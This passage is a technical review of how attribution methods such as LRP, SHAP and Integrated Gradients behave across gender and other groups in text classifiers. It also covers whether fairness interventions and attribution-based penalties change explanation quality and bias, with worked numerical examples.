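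That conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm from mass accuracy. For one sentence, Gradient×Input gave high importance to "she" in one version of BERT and to "Bella" in another. If the second model used the name, the explanation was faithful in highlighting it, and the low score reflects the model's associations rather than an error in the explanation. Fine-tuning both the attention layers and the embeddings gave worse scores than fine-tuning the embeddings alone, which is odd if more training on balanced text removes bias.

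Gradient×Input did much better on a small one-layer attention model trained only on GECO, where it was the best method. Wilming and colleagues stress that this model has no bias from earlier training, but it is also far shallower than BERT, and gradients tend to be noisier in deep networks. Running CP-LRP on both models would help separate these two possible causes, because it avoids some of Gradient×Input's errors. The main results combine male, female and non-binary sentences, so they show how correct the explanations are overall but not whether they are equally correct for each gender.

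### Gender gaps in six attribution methods

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using the male and female sentences in GECO. It also used 1,675 sentence pairs about stereotypes, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and descriptions of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. The models were BERT, TinyBERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and FairBERTa, which was trained to reduce gender bias.

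The six methods were gradients, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input once more, LIME and SHAP. LRP was not among them. Dhaini and colleagues scored each explanation on seven measures:

- Four measure faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a "soft" version of each, which masks part of a word's embedding instead of deleting the word.
- Two measure complexity, meaning how far the attribution is spread over many words.
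- One measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

The researchers trained each model five times and compared the scores for male and female texts. Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4 per cent showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. In 54.8 per cent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. That threshold is low because, if scores follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.2 means that a random text from the higher-scoring gender scores above one from the other about 56 per cent of the time.

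| Method | Comparisons with a significant gap of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients × input | 60% |
| SHAP | 59% |
| LIME | 57% |
| Gradient | 51.3% |
| Gradient×Input | 51.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 49% |

Neither gender consistently received worse explanations. On the faithfulness measures, which gender received worse explanations depended more on the model than on the attribution method. Dhaini and colleagues also suggest that larger models may have fewer gender gaps, partly because RoBERTa-large had few on COMPAS. However, their accuracy figures indicate that RoBERTa-large predicted the same outcome for every defendant in that dataset, so the attribution methods had little to explain.

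Researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO, a dataset with perfectly balanced male and female sentences, to rule out bias from earlier training. More than 80 per cent of comparisons still showed a significant gap in explanation quality between male and female sentences. The researchers concluded that the attribution methods themselves contribute to the disparities.

Balanced data cannot establish whether explanations serve men and women equally well, because in GECO the gender is also the label. A gap between male and female sentences is therefore a gap between two classes, which a model can detect in different ways. Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 0.95 if the sentence contains a female word and 0.05 otherwise. It classifies every sentence correctly. Deleting "she" and "her" from a female sentence lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.95 to 0.05,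 so comprehensiveness can reach 0.90. Deleting "he" and "his" from a male sentence changes nothing, because the model predicts "male" whenever there is no female word, so no attribution method could score above zero on male sentences.

Each model's gaps tend to have the same direction under different methods, which fits this explanation. The stereotype pairs are a better test because gender affects the label without being the label, and in COMPAS gender is even less directly related to the label. Gaps were less frequent on both but did not disappear. However, the male and female descriptions in COMPAS also differ in other ways, such as the number of earlier offences.

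Differences in the inputs can produce a gap in explanation quality between groups even when group membership has no direct effect. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined explanations that language models wrote from SHAP scores. Differences in faithfulness mostly disadvantaged women and young employees, but they came from the values of other features, not from gender or age. Explanations of a text classifier could show a similar gap if biographies of women were longer or used different vocabulary. LRP could have this problem, since CP-LRP agreed less with leave-one-out on long film reviews than on short ones.

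### How unequal accuracy distorts a comparison between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a result that shows what an auditor would get wrong. Write the explanation's output as the model's output plus an error, E(x) = B(x) + ε(x). Averaging over each group and subtracting gives:

gap in E = gap in B + (mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 0)

If the model predicts success for 60 per cent of both men and women, but the explanation implies 65 per cent for men and 55 per cent for women, the auditor sees a 10-point gap that does not exist. Equal errors in both groups would not change the gap, however large they were.

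The same arithmetic applies to sensitive-token reliance, with the relevance of a group term in place of E and its actual effect on the logit in place of B. The following invented audits compare biographies of women and men:

| Audit | Actual effect, women | Average relevance, women | Actual effect, men | Average relevance, men | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reliance | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
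| Unequal reliance | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| No reliance, absolute scores | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In the top row, LRP understates the effect of gender words more for men than for women, so the auditor reports a difference that isn't there. In the middle row, the same kind of error hides a real difference.

Averaging absolute LRP scores can make errors look like a difference between groups. Suppose the model ignores gender, but LRP's errors are +0.1 and −0.1 equally often for women, and +0.4 and −0.4 equally often for men. The signed averages are both zero. Wang and colleagues average absolute values to stop opposite effects from cancelling, but this also stops the errors from cancelling. The averages are then 0.1 for women and 0.4 for men, so the model appears to rely on gender four times as heavily for men.

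An auditor can check for such errors by swapping the group terms in a random sample of texts from each group and comparing the change in the logit with the change the relevance scores imply. Reporting the average error and its spread separately for each group would show whether a gap in relevance is larger than the gap in error. A single correlation over all the texts would not show this, because it can be high when the method works well for the larger group but fails for the smaller one.

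## Whether fairer models have better explanations

Brandl and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base in several ways meant to make it either fairer or easier to explain, then measured both properties. They concluded that improving one does not improve the other. A developer might have expected explanations to improve when a classifier is retrained to treat groups more equally, because a model that no longer uses "she" to recognise nurses has to use words like "nursing", which are the words people mark as reasons.

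### Training data that tie gender to occupation

Their controlled experiment used the skewed training data, in which every psychologist, like every nurse, was a woman, and every dentist and physician, like every surgeon, was a man. The test set kept its ordinary mix. Brandl and colleagues compared ordinary training with four fairness methods:

- Gender neutralisation replaces pronouns, titles and names with neutral ones, in the test texts as well as the training texts.
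- GroupDRO gives more weight during training to the groups that the model currently handles worst.
- Spectral decoupling penalises large logits, on the theory that an overconfident model relies on too few clues.
- Debiased focal loss trains a second classifier to predict when the main model will be right, and penalises the main model when its success is too predictable.

They also used oversampling, which repeats biographies from the smaller group in each occupation. They applied it only to the ordinary data because the skewed data had no biographies of male nurses to repeat.

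The first four numeric columns show normalised LRP scores, and the last two show F1 on the groups missing from the training data.

| Training | "she", for nurse | "mrs.", for nurse | "he", for nurse | "she", for surgeon | F1, male nurses | F1, female surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 14.8 |
| GroupDRO | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 48.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 38.7 |
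| Debiased focal loss | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Neutralisation | – | – | – | – | 61.5 | 69.1 |

LRP gave gendered words high scores in all four models that failed on male nurses, so it detected the problem. The size of the scores was less informative. GroupDRO did much better than ordinary training on female surgeons, yet "she" counted against "surgeon" equally under both methods. Debiased focal loss moved the score closer to zero but did not change performance.

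The low scores under spectral decoupling may come from the normalisation. Brandl and colleagues applied softmax to the positive and negative scores separately, and softmax flattens differences when all the scores are small. If "she" has a relevance of 3 and another word has 1, softmax gives "she" 0.88. If both relevances are 18 times smaller, it gives "she" 0.53. Spectral decoupling made the logits about 18 times smaller on the ordinary biographies, and relevance shrinks with the logit. An auditor who compared the normalised scores could therefore mistake a less confident model for one that relies less on gender.

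A small gap between men and women can also be misleading. Debiased focal loss cut the gap in macro-F1 (the average F1 over the five occupations) from 11.3 points to 1.8, but the model still identified no male nurses. It did badly on men in some occupations and on women in the others, so the averages were nearly equal.

Neutralisation left a gap of only 0.4 points, but its score of 61.5 on male nurses was below the 74.1 it reached on a third version of the data, in which Brandl and colleagues had removed biographies until each occupation had as many men as women. That version contained only 304 nurses, compared with 1,486 in the skewed one. Words such as "husband" may have preserved some of the link between gender and occupation in the skewed data. But 152 of the 8,000 biographies in the full training set were of male nurses. At that rate, the test set would contain about 19, which is too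 few to be sure.

### Results on ordinary biographies

Brandl and colleagues then trained models on the unaltered data and added three that select their own rationales. In the simplest, a selector passes only the highest-scoring words to a predictor. The three-player version adds an opponent trained to predict the label from the remaining words, to discourage the selector from leaving out useful ones. The third, rationale-to-attention, also trains a predictor that receives the text weighted by the selector's scores, and keeps the two predictors' performance close.

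In the table, agreement is the percentage of the k words people marked in Eberle and colleagues' rationales that are also among the model's k top-ranked words. Higher sufficiency is better.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Gender gap, test | Gender gap, validation | Gender probe accuracy | Sufficiency (AOPC) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 52.0 |
| Oversampling | 87.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 96.6 | 88.0 | 47.8 |
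| Neutralisation | 87.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 65.4 | 88.0 | 48.7 |
| GroupDRO | 87.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 98.2 | 88.4 | 48.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 87.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 96.0 | 88.5 | 49.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | 87.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 96.2 | 87.3 | 45.5 |
| Selector and predictor | 85.3 | 1.7 | 5.8 | – | 78.1 | 45.7 |
| Three-player | 86.4 | 3.1 | 6.0 | – | 79.6 | 44.3 |
| Rationale-to-attention | 86.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 | – | 82.9 | 50.7 |

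Three of the five fairness methods widened the gender gap on the test set, and Brandl and colleagues concluded that bias mitigation does not always produce fairer models. On the validation set, however, all five narrowed the gap. With ordinary training, men scored higher than women on the validation set but lower on the test set, so the disadvantaged group also differed between the two sets.

Such reversals are unsurprising with so few male nurses. A model that finds 14 of 19 and wrongly labels four other men as nurses has an F1 of 76 for male nurses. Missing one more reduces that to 72 and lowers men's macro-F1 by 0.7 points. Three such biographies could account for the difference between a gap of 2.0 and one of 4.2. Averaging over three training runs, as Brandl and colleagues did, does not remove this uncertainty, because every run used the same test biographies.

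The contrast is larger in the probe results, where every fairness method except neutralisation made gender slightly easier to recover from the model's vectors. With neutralisation, the probe's accuracy was 65.4 per cent, close to what De-Arteaga and colleagues got from biographies without explicit gender words. If the probe's biographies were neutralised like the test biographies, this figure may reflect the texts more than the model.

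Agreement with the human rationales fell from 52.0 to 48.7 after neutralisation. A rise might have been expected, since the rationales contain no gendered words and every pronoun among the top k takes the place of a word that people might have marked. Agreement also fell for the other four fairness methods, but all five comparisons use the same ordinary model. If that model scored well by luck on the 100 annotated biographies, every alternative would look worse.

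### Why removing gender need not close the gap

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) gives a theoretical argument for separating the two. In its hypothetical example, people from the north, east, south and west write short opinions. Southerners use "northern" as an insult, so a sentiment classifier learns that the word is negative. Removing that association makes the classifier less accurate on southerners' opinions and no more accurate on northerners', because northerners never use the word.

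They also compared 13 language models on three measures of gender association and two measures of how well the models' word predictions matched those of men and women. The models with the strongest associations were not reliably the least fair.

Cabello and colleagues' argument is about the people who write a text, and it depends on the assumption that they do not use their own group's terms more often or differently than others do. In the biographies, the groups are the people described, and "she" appears mainly in texts about women. Changing how a classifier treats "she" should therefore directly affect how it classifies women's biographies. The thought experiment shows that bias and unequal performance need not occur together, but it does not explain the biography results.

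### A sufficiency score from another model

Brandl and colleagues measured faithfulness by sufficiency, but computed it for every model with a separate classifier, RoBERTa-large. This scored all the explanations on the same scale, avoiding the problem that AOPC values from different models are not directly comparable, but it also changed what the score measures.

Suppose a small classifier predicts "nurse" because of the word "she". A faithful explanation ranks "she" first, while an unfaithful one might rank "nursing" first. If RoBERTa-large gives "nurse" a probability of 0.3 from "she" alone and 0.85 from "nursing" alone, the unfaithful explanation gets the better score. Explanations score higher on this test when they pick words that are informative about the occupation, whether or not the explained model used those words.

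The predictors in the self-selecting models receive only the selected words, so Brandl and colleagues call these models' explanations faithful by design. Yet the explanations had the lowest sufficiency scores in the table. Either the design does not fully guarantee faithfulness, or the sufficiency score does not measure it.

Both may be true, because the guarantee covers only the predictor, while the selector reads the whole text. The selector could pass on "patient" when the text contains "she" and "clinic" when it doesn't, and the predictor could learn to treat "patient" as a signal for "nurse" and "clinic" as a signal for "surgeon". The rationale would then contain no pronoun, even though gender had determined the prediction.

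### Court cases

The second dataset consists of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Brandl and colleagues used 4,500 cases, each labelled with one of five articles of the Convention, and compared cases against Eastern European states with the rest. They left out neutralisation because the places and organisations named in a case can reveal which state it is against.

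The judgments are long, so the explanations rank paragraphs instead of words. The reference rationales are the paragraphs that the judges cited in their rulings, which Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues extracted automatically for *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021). A legal expert marked relevant paragraphs by hand in only 50 cases. The extracted rationales cover 31 per cent of the paragraphs in the original test set, so choosing paragraphs at random would give an agreement of about 31.

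| Training | Gap between groups | Sufficiency (AOPC) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 77.4 | 48.8 |
| Oversampling | 2.5 | 77.0 | 50.5 |
| GroupDRO | 3.0 | 77.9 | 49.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 2.9 | 78.8 | 49.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 0.5 | 78.2 | 49.2 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.6 | 73.2 | 57.1 |
| Three-player | 2.5 | 73.3 | 54.0 |
| Rationale-to-attention | 0.8 | 74.5 | 50.9 |

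With ordinary training, the two groups' scores differed by only 0.2 points, so a fairness method had almost nothing to remove. Spectral decoupling widened the gap to 2.9 points but improved both scores, from 83.1 to 84.2 for Eastern European states and from 83.3 to 87.1 for the others. For some articles, there are also very few cases against states outside Eastern Europe. Only 31 of the 3,500 training cases concern property claims against these states. At the same rate, the test set would contain about four such cases, and they determine a fifth of the group's macro-F1.

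The self-selecting models matched the judges' citations better than LRP did, the reverse of most of the biography results. But a lawyer would not necessarily pick a paragraph that judges cite as the reason for a label. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports that lawyers did not accept the rationales extracted from this court's cases.

### Whether the results establish independence

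Brandl and colleagues describe fairness and explainability as independent. To support that claim, a study has to rule out a substantial relationship, not merely fail to find one. Across the six biography models they explained with LRP, the correlation between the test gap and agreement with human rationales is −0.15. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.86 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction.

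The correlation changes to 0.77 when the validation gaps replace the test gaps, meaning that the less fair models agreed better with people. Its interval also includes zero. The results do not establish that fairness and explanation quality are independent, or that fairness makes explanations worse.

Sufficiency varies even less, by only 1.2 points among those six models and 1.8 points among the five court models explained with LRP, which leaves little to correlate. The published abstract limits the claim to "our analysis", but some of the paper's text states it more broadly.

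Hate speech data suggest that training a classifier to be fairer may make the quality of its explanations more even across targeted groups. Talukdar and colleagues trained RoBERTa with an adversary, a second network trained to identify the targeted group from the classifier's internal vector, while the classifier was trained to prevent this. With Integrated Gradients, average agreement with human rationales barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.56, but the largest difference in agreement between targeted groups fell from 0.058 to 0.036. With SHAP, that difference fell from 0.049 to 0.028.

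This supports a link between removing group information and more equal explanations. It does not show that fairer predictions produce more equal explanations, because the comparison reports only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each group. The figures also need some caution because the ordinary RoBERTa model has an accuracy of 0.692 in the main results but 0.748 in this comparison.

### A debiasing penalty that changed only the explanations

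In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) also studied cases from the human rights court, using LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. Their classifier predicts which of ten articles an applicant claims the state violated. They measured sufficiency on the same model they explained, which avoids the main problem with Brandl and colleagues' score.

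Their intervention builds on the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology which holds that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence. They took 38 pairs of opposites, such as "sincere" and "dishonest" or "capable" and "incapable", and added a penalty during training when a pair's vectors were too similar:

penalty = average over pairs of max(0, cos(h(w⁺), h(w⁻)) + 0.5)

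Here h(w) is the model's final-layer vector for a word, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A pair with a similarity of 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.7. The penalty is zero only when the similarity is −0.5 or below.

As a control, they repeated the experiment with the same words in random pairs. The table gives averages over five training runs, each compared with ordinary training. Disparity is the difference in how often the model predicts an alleged violation for two groups of cases. Lower sufficiency is better here.

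| Measure | Ordinary | Opposites | Ordinary, for the control | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.657 |
| Disparity, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Disparity, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 5% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.162 |

Disparity hardly changed, but the sufficiency of the SHAP explanations got worse in all five runs. Random pairs had nearly the same effect, so this did not depend on warmth or competence. The sufficiency of the Integrated Gradients explanations also got worse, from 0.126 to 0.195 at the same cut-off. When El Kacemi and colleagues repeated the test on general-purpose models, SHAP sufficiency got worse in four of six runs. On average, it got clearly worse for RoBERTa but hardly changed for BERT.

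The gender result provides little information about women and men, because El Kacemi and colleagues put a case in the protected group if it contained any of 40 gender words, including "he" and "man" as well as "she" and "woman". The result therefore compares 931 cases that mention gender with 69 that do not. The ethnicity comparison, with 136 cases against 864, is more meaningful, though its list also includes general words such as "minority" and "race".

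The sufficiency scores raise a different doubt. Keeping more of the top-ranked tokens should bring a prediction closer to the original and so lower the score. When the share of tokens kept rose from 1 to 10 per cent, the ordinary model's score barely changed, from 0.129 to 0.128, and the penalised model's score got worse, from 0.160 to 0.180. At least nine tenths of the tokens in these texts were masks, so the penalty may have changed how LegalBERT reacts to masks rather than how well SHAP explains its predictions on real judgments. Repeating the test with randomly ranked tokens would show how much the choice of tokens mattered.

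El Kacemi and colleagues used KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that adds some noise to the scores. It estimates token scores from predictions on altered copies of the text, and they used 128 copies for texts of up to 512 tokens. Many different sets of scores can fit so few predictions. Integrated Gradients does not have this limitation and shows a change in the same direction, which supports the result.

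Both court studies found that their interventions did not reliably make predictions more equal, and that explanation scores did not show whether they had. The studies differ in the task, the definition of the groups and the attribution method. El Kacemi and colleagues did not use LRP, so LRP explanations of their penalised model might not have deteriorated. They acknowledge that a better test needs an intervention that changes fairness.

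On the skewed biographies, neutralisation cut the models' gender gap from 11.3 points to 0.4. Brandl and colleagues report no sufficiency or agreement scores for those models, but their word lists suggest a possible link between fairness and better explanations. For female nurses, "rn" and "diabetes" replaced "mrs." and "she" among the five highest-scoring words after neutralisation. The new words are much closer to the kind that people marked.

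## Reducing bias by penalising or removing attributed words

Neutralisation rewrites the text. A developer can also leave the text alone and train the classifier to place less attribution on group terms. Wang and colleagues write the training loss as:

L = L_task + α · L_debias

L_task is the ordinary classification loss. L_debias grows with the attribution on the sensitive tokens, and α sets its weight. Developers can also use attributions to choose which words to remove from the training text or which components to remove from the model.

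### One training step

Suppose a classifier's toxicity logit is a sum of word weights, currently 1.0 for "Muslims" and 0.4 for "disgusting". A training comment labelled "toxic" contains both words, so its logit is 1.4 and its probability of "toxic" is 0.80. In this linear model a word's attribution equals its weight, so let L_debias be the squared weight of "Muslims".

Training computes the slope of the loss for each weight and moves the weight in the opposite direction. The task loss has a slope of −0.20 for both words and would raise both weights. The penalty has a slope of 2.0 for "Muslims" and zero for "disgusting". With a step size of 0.5, the results are:

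| α | Weight of "Muslims" | Weight of "disgusting" | Probability of "toxic", this comment | Probability of "toxic", harmless comment that mentions Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Without the penalty, the step strengthens the association between Muslims and toxicity. At α = 0.1 the two slopes cancel. At α = 1 the step lowers the toxicity score of the harmless comment, but also that of the toxic one. Later steps can make up for this by raising the weight of "disgusting". If a toxic comment contains no other word that the model has learned to associate with toxicity, a large α makes the model classify it as harmless.

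In a deep network, the attribution depends on nearly all the weights. Penalising a gradient-based attribution also requires differentiating a gradient during training, which takes more time and memory.

### Penalties on identity terms

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a small convolutional network to detect toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They penalised the squared difference between a token's Integrated Gradients score and a target value, which was zero for identity terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With it, the probabilities were 0.141 and 0.144.

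They also filled template sentences with different identity terms and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. With the penalty, this sum fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and the same sum for false negatives fell from 3.51 to 0.11. Accuracy on the Wikipedia comments rose slightly, from 95.5 to 95.8 per cent. But the penalty made little difference on real comments that contained identity terms, where false positives fell from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent of comments and false negatives rose from 5.7 to 5.8 per cent. The templates probably exaggerate the effect, as with the earlier sentence about where a film was made.

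Replacing every identity term with the same special token brought both sums to zero, because the classifier could no longer tell the terms apart. But it also lowered F1 on the whole test set from 0.728 to 0.607, whereas the penalised model reached 0.752. Training with the penalty took 30 minutes instead of one, because Integrated Gradients needed 50 gradients per text. Using 10 gradients instead reduced the time to six minutes.

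Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied a similar penalty to BERT in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They trained it on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and penalised the squared attributions of 25 group identifiers. One version computed the attributions with plain occlusion. Another used Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which averages the effect of masking a word over many versions of the text in which a language model has rewritten the neighbouring words.

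To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers and assumed that none was hate speech. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training | F1, Gab posts | Accuracy, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identifiers deleted from the text | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
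| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

Raising α from 0.1 to 1.0 under SOC gained 6.9 points on the news articles and lost 2.9 on the Gab posts. Deleting the identifiers did about as well on the news articles but lost more on Gab, mainly because the classifier missed more hate speech. The F1 gain at α = 0.1 may be due to chance, since F1 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 3.2 points. The same α can have very different effects with different attribution methods, as plain occlusion at 0.1 had about the same effect on the news articles as SOC at 1.0.

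Kennedy and colleagues suggest that penalising SOC scores preserves accuracy because the model can still use combinations of words. In the earlier pair of toxicity classifiers, the group term would have a high SOC score in A whatever the context. In B it would score close to zero, because few of the rewritten contexts would contain the "not" that B also needs, so the penalty would barely change B.

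### Where the word list comes from

A penalty acts only on the words a developer lists. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested the SOC penalty on English tweets labelled for misogyny, then repeated the training without "woman" and "women" on the list. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each model separated hateful from harmless template sentences that mention the same identity term. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

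| Training | AUC within identity terms | F1 for hateful tweets, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| SOC penalty, full list | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| SOC penalty, two words missing | 68.6 | 43.7 |
| Attention entropy | 80.1 | 70.8 |

When two words were missing from the list, the penalised model did worse than ordinary BERT on both measures. Even penalising the full list lowered performance on real tweets by almost ten points, so the small losses that Kennedy and colleagues found do not hold for every dataset.

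The last row is their own method, which needs no list. It rewards the model for spreading each token's attention over more of the text. They average the attention weights over the heads, apply softmax to get weights a, and calculate the entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

Training subtracts α times the sum of each layer's average entropy from the loss. In a text of four tokens, evenly spread attention has an entropy of 1.39. Attention of 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17 before the extra softmax and 1.28 after it. The extra softmax therefore gives quite different attention patterns similar entropies, and α has to compensate for this.

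The method also improved AUC on a second English dataset, from 69.4 to 74.3. On Italian tweets, AUC rose from 47.3 to 48.6, which is still no better than guessing. When Wang and colleagues later tried attention entropy on BERT, the disparity in false negative rates fell from 12.0 to 7.1 points for gender and from 30.9 to 26.5 for religion, but rose from 10.0 to 11.7 for race. Because the method treats all words alike, it may have little effect on a group term that already draws on a wide context.

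A developer could also use attributions to build the list of words to penalise. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on Gab posts for 1,000 steps and looked for words that often appeared in harmless posts classified as hateful. They kept those with high SOC scores, penalised them for the next 1,000 steps, and then trained for another 1,000 without the penalty.

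The resulting list contained 12 of the 25 words on a manual list and 20 others, including "immigrant" and "liberal". It also contained "nazi" and "terrorist", which can be fair evidence of hate speech. It omitted "homosexual" and "transgender" because the model's reliance on these words mostly produced correct answers. F1 was 48.0 with the resulting list, compared with 48.6 for ordinary training and 44.9 for a penalty on the manual list throughout training. Some of the advantage over the manual list may come from the final training stage, which had no penalty, rather than from the choice of words.

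### Training results for race, gender and religion

Wang and colleagues compared penalties based on different attribution methods, using the same comments and group terms as in their detection tests. L_debias was the average reliance on the sensitive tokens in a comment. They trained each model for one type of bias and averaged the results over three runs.

The disparity in false negative rates fell substantially for all three types of bias. Other improvements depended on the type:

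| Bias | Other measures that improved |
|---|---|
| Race | Individual unfairness |
| Gender | Disparity in accuracy |
| Religion | Disparities in accuracy and false positive rates |

For gender, most methods reduced the disparities in accuracy and false negative rates with little or no loss of accuracy. A penalty on the absolute gradient values raised accuracy and reduced individual unfairness. Attention weights and Attention Flow worked well on BERT, and Gradient×Input balanced accuracy and fairness well across models. Results on Jigsaw were similar, and combining a penalty with a traditional debiasing method worked better than either alone.

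These results conflict with earlier work by Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *You shouldn’t trust me*, who modified trained models so that attributions changed a great deal while accuracy hardly moved. Wang and colleagues cite that work as evidence that reducing the influence of sensitive features can make a model both less accurate and less fair. They attribute their better results to how they chose α. Dimanov and colleagues had tuned for accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues maximised the harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness on validation data:

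score = 2 · accuracy · (100 − unfairness) / (accuracy + 100 − unfairness)

For race, ordinary BERT had a test accuracy of 78.4 per cent and a false negative disparity of 10.0 points, for a score of 83.8. A model with no disparity would need an accuracy of only 72.1 per cent to match that score. Tuning for this score can therefore select a model with no disparity over ordinary BERT even if it is six points less accurate, whereas tuning for accuracy never would.

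That explanation is plausible, but another of their results casts some doubt on it. When they ranked debiased models, group disparities on the validation set predicted those on the test set no better than chance. If the same is true across values of α, choosing α by a group disparity would help little, and most of the improvement must come from the penalty itself. Individual unfairness was much more predictable, so tuning for it makes more sense.

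They also selected a separate model for each fairness measure. The lower disparity in false negatives and the lower individual unfairness may therefore come from models with different values of α, and a company can deploy only one of them.

### Why LRP is harder to use as a penalty

Wang and colleagues did not test LRP, and they left out DeepLift, DecompX and KernelSHAP because those methods are hard to differentiate. A CP-LRP penalty looks easy to add, but it could not update the query and key matrices. CP-LRP is Gradient×Input, one of the better penalties, with a few values held constant. These include the attention weights, which `detach()` freezes so that no gradient passes through them. The query and key matrices affect the output only through those weights, so the penalty can change where the model attends only indirectly, by changing the token vectors that later layers receive.

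In the earlier attention head, "graduated" attends to "she" with a weight of 0.75, and "she" has a relevance of 0.82. A slightly larger embedding for "graduated" would increase the attention on "she" and raise its relevance at a rate of 0.23. If the attention weights are detached, the software computes this rate as zero, so the penalty can reduce what "she" adds to the average but cannot train the head to attend to another word.

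CP-LRP gives no relevance to a pronoun that affects only the attention weights. Training could therefore lower the penalty by moving gender information from the values to the attention weights, where it would still affect the prediction.

The method can still work when a gradient is blocked. Liu and Avci treated part of the Integrated Gradients calculation as constant, so their penalty could not update the word embeddings. The classification loss still updated them in response to changes elsewhere in the network. The words closest to "gay" were insults after ordinary training, but most were unrelated words after training with the penalty.

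AttnLRP assigns relevance to the attention weights, but its software, LXT, replaces the usual gradients with relevance scores during the backward pass, according to the documentation page *Latent Feature Attribution*. Training needs the usual gradients for L_task, so a developer would have to run two versions of the network with shared weights.

Writing out the LRP rules by hand would keep the attention weights adjustable, but dividing by zⱼ could make training unstable. In the earlier example of contributions that nearly cancel, the share of 200 has a slope of −20,000 with respect to their sum, so the developer would need a stabiliser.

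Any LRP penalty would also need to act on each embedding dimension separately, because a penalty on a token's total relevance would miss positive and negative contributions that cancel out. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with Gradient×Input by penalising the L1 or L2 norm.

### Removing parts of a model

LRP also assigns relevance to neurons, attention heads and weights, so a developer can use it to edit a trained model without further training. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to score attention heads in a transformer, stopping the backward pass at the heads instead of continuing to the words. According to its subtitle, a few specialised heads contribute most to the model's performance and the rest can be removed.

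Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, extended the idea to single weights in the Llama and OPT language models. To correct a model, they average each component's relevance over general text, such as Wikipedia, and again over examples of toxic output. They then contrast the two averages and set to zero the components that matter mainly for toxic output. For example:

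| Component | Relevance, toxic examples | Relevance, general text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The first component matters more for toxic output, but the model also needs it for everything else, so the method removes the second component. Hatefi and colleagues report that this corrects the behaviour without fine-tuning and preserves general performance.

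Making a model's output less toxic is a different goal from making a classifier fair. A model that no longer writes insults about Muslims may still flag harmless comments that mention them. To test the method on bias, researchers could contrast comments that the classifier flags only because of the group term with comments that it flags correctly, then compare individual unfairness before and after pruning.

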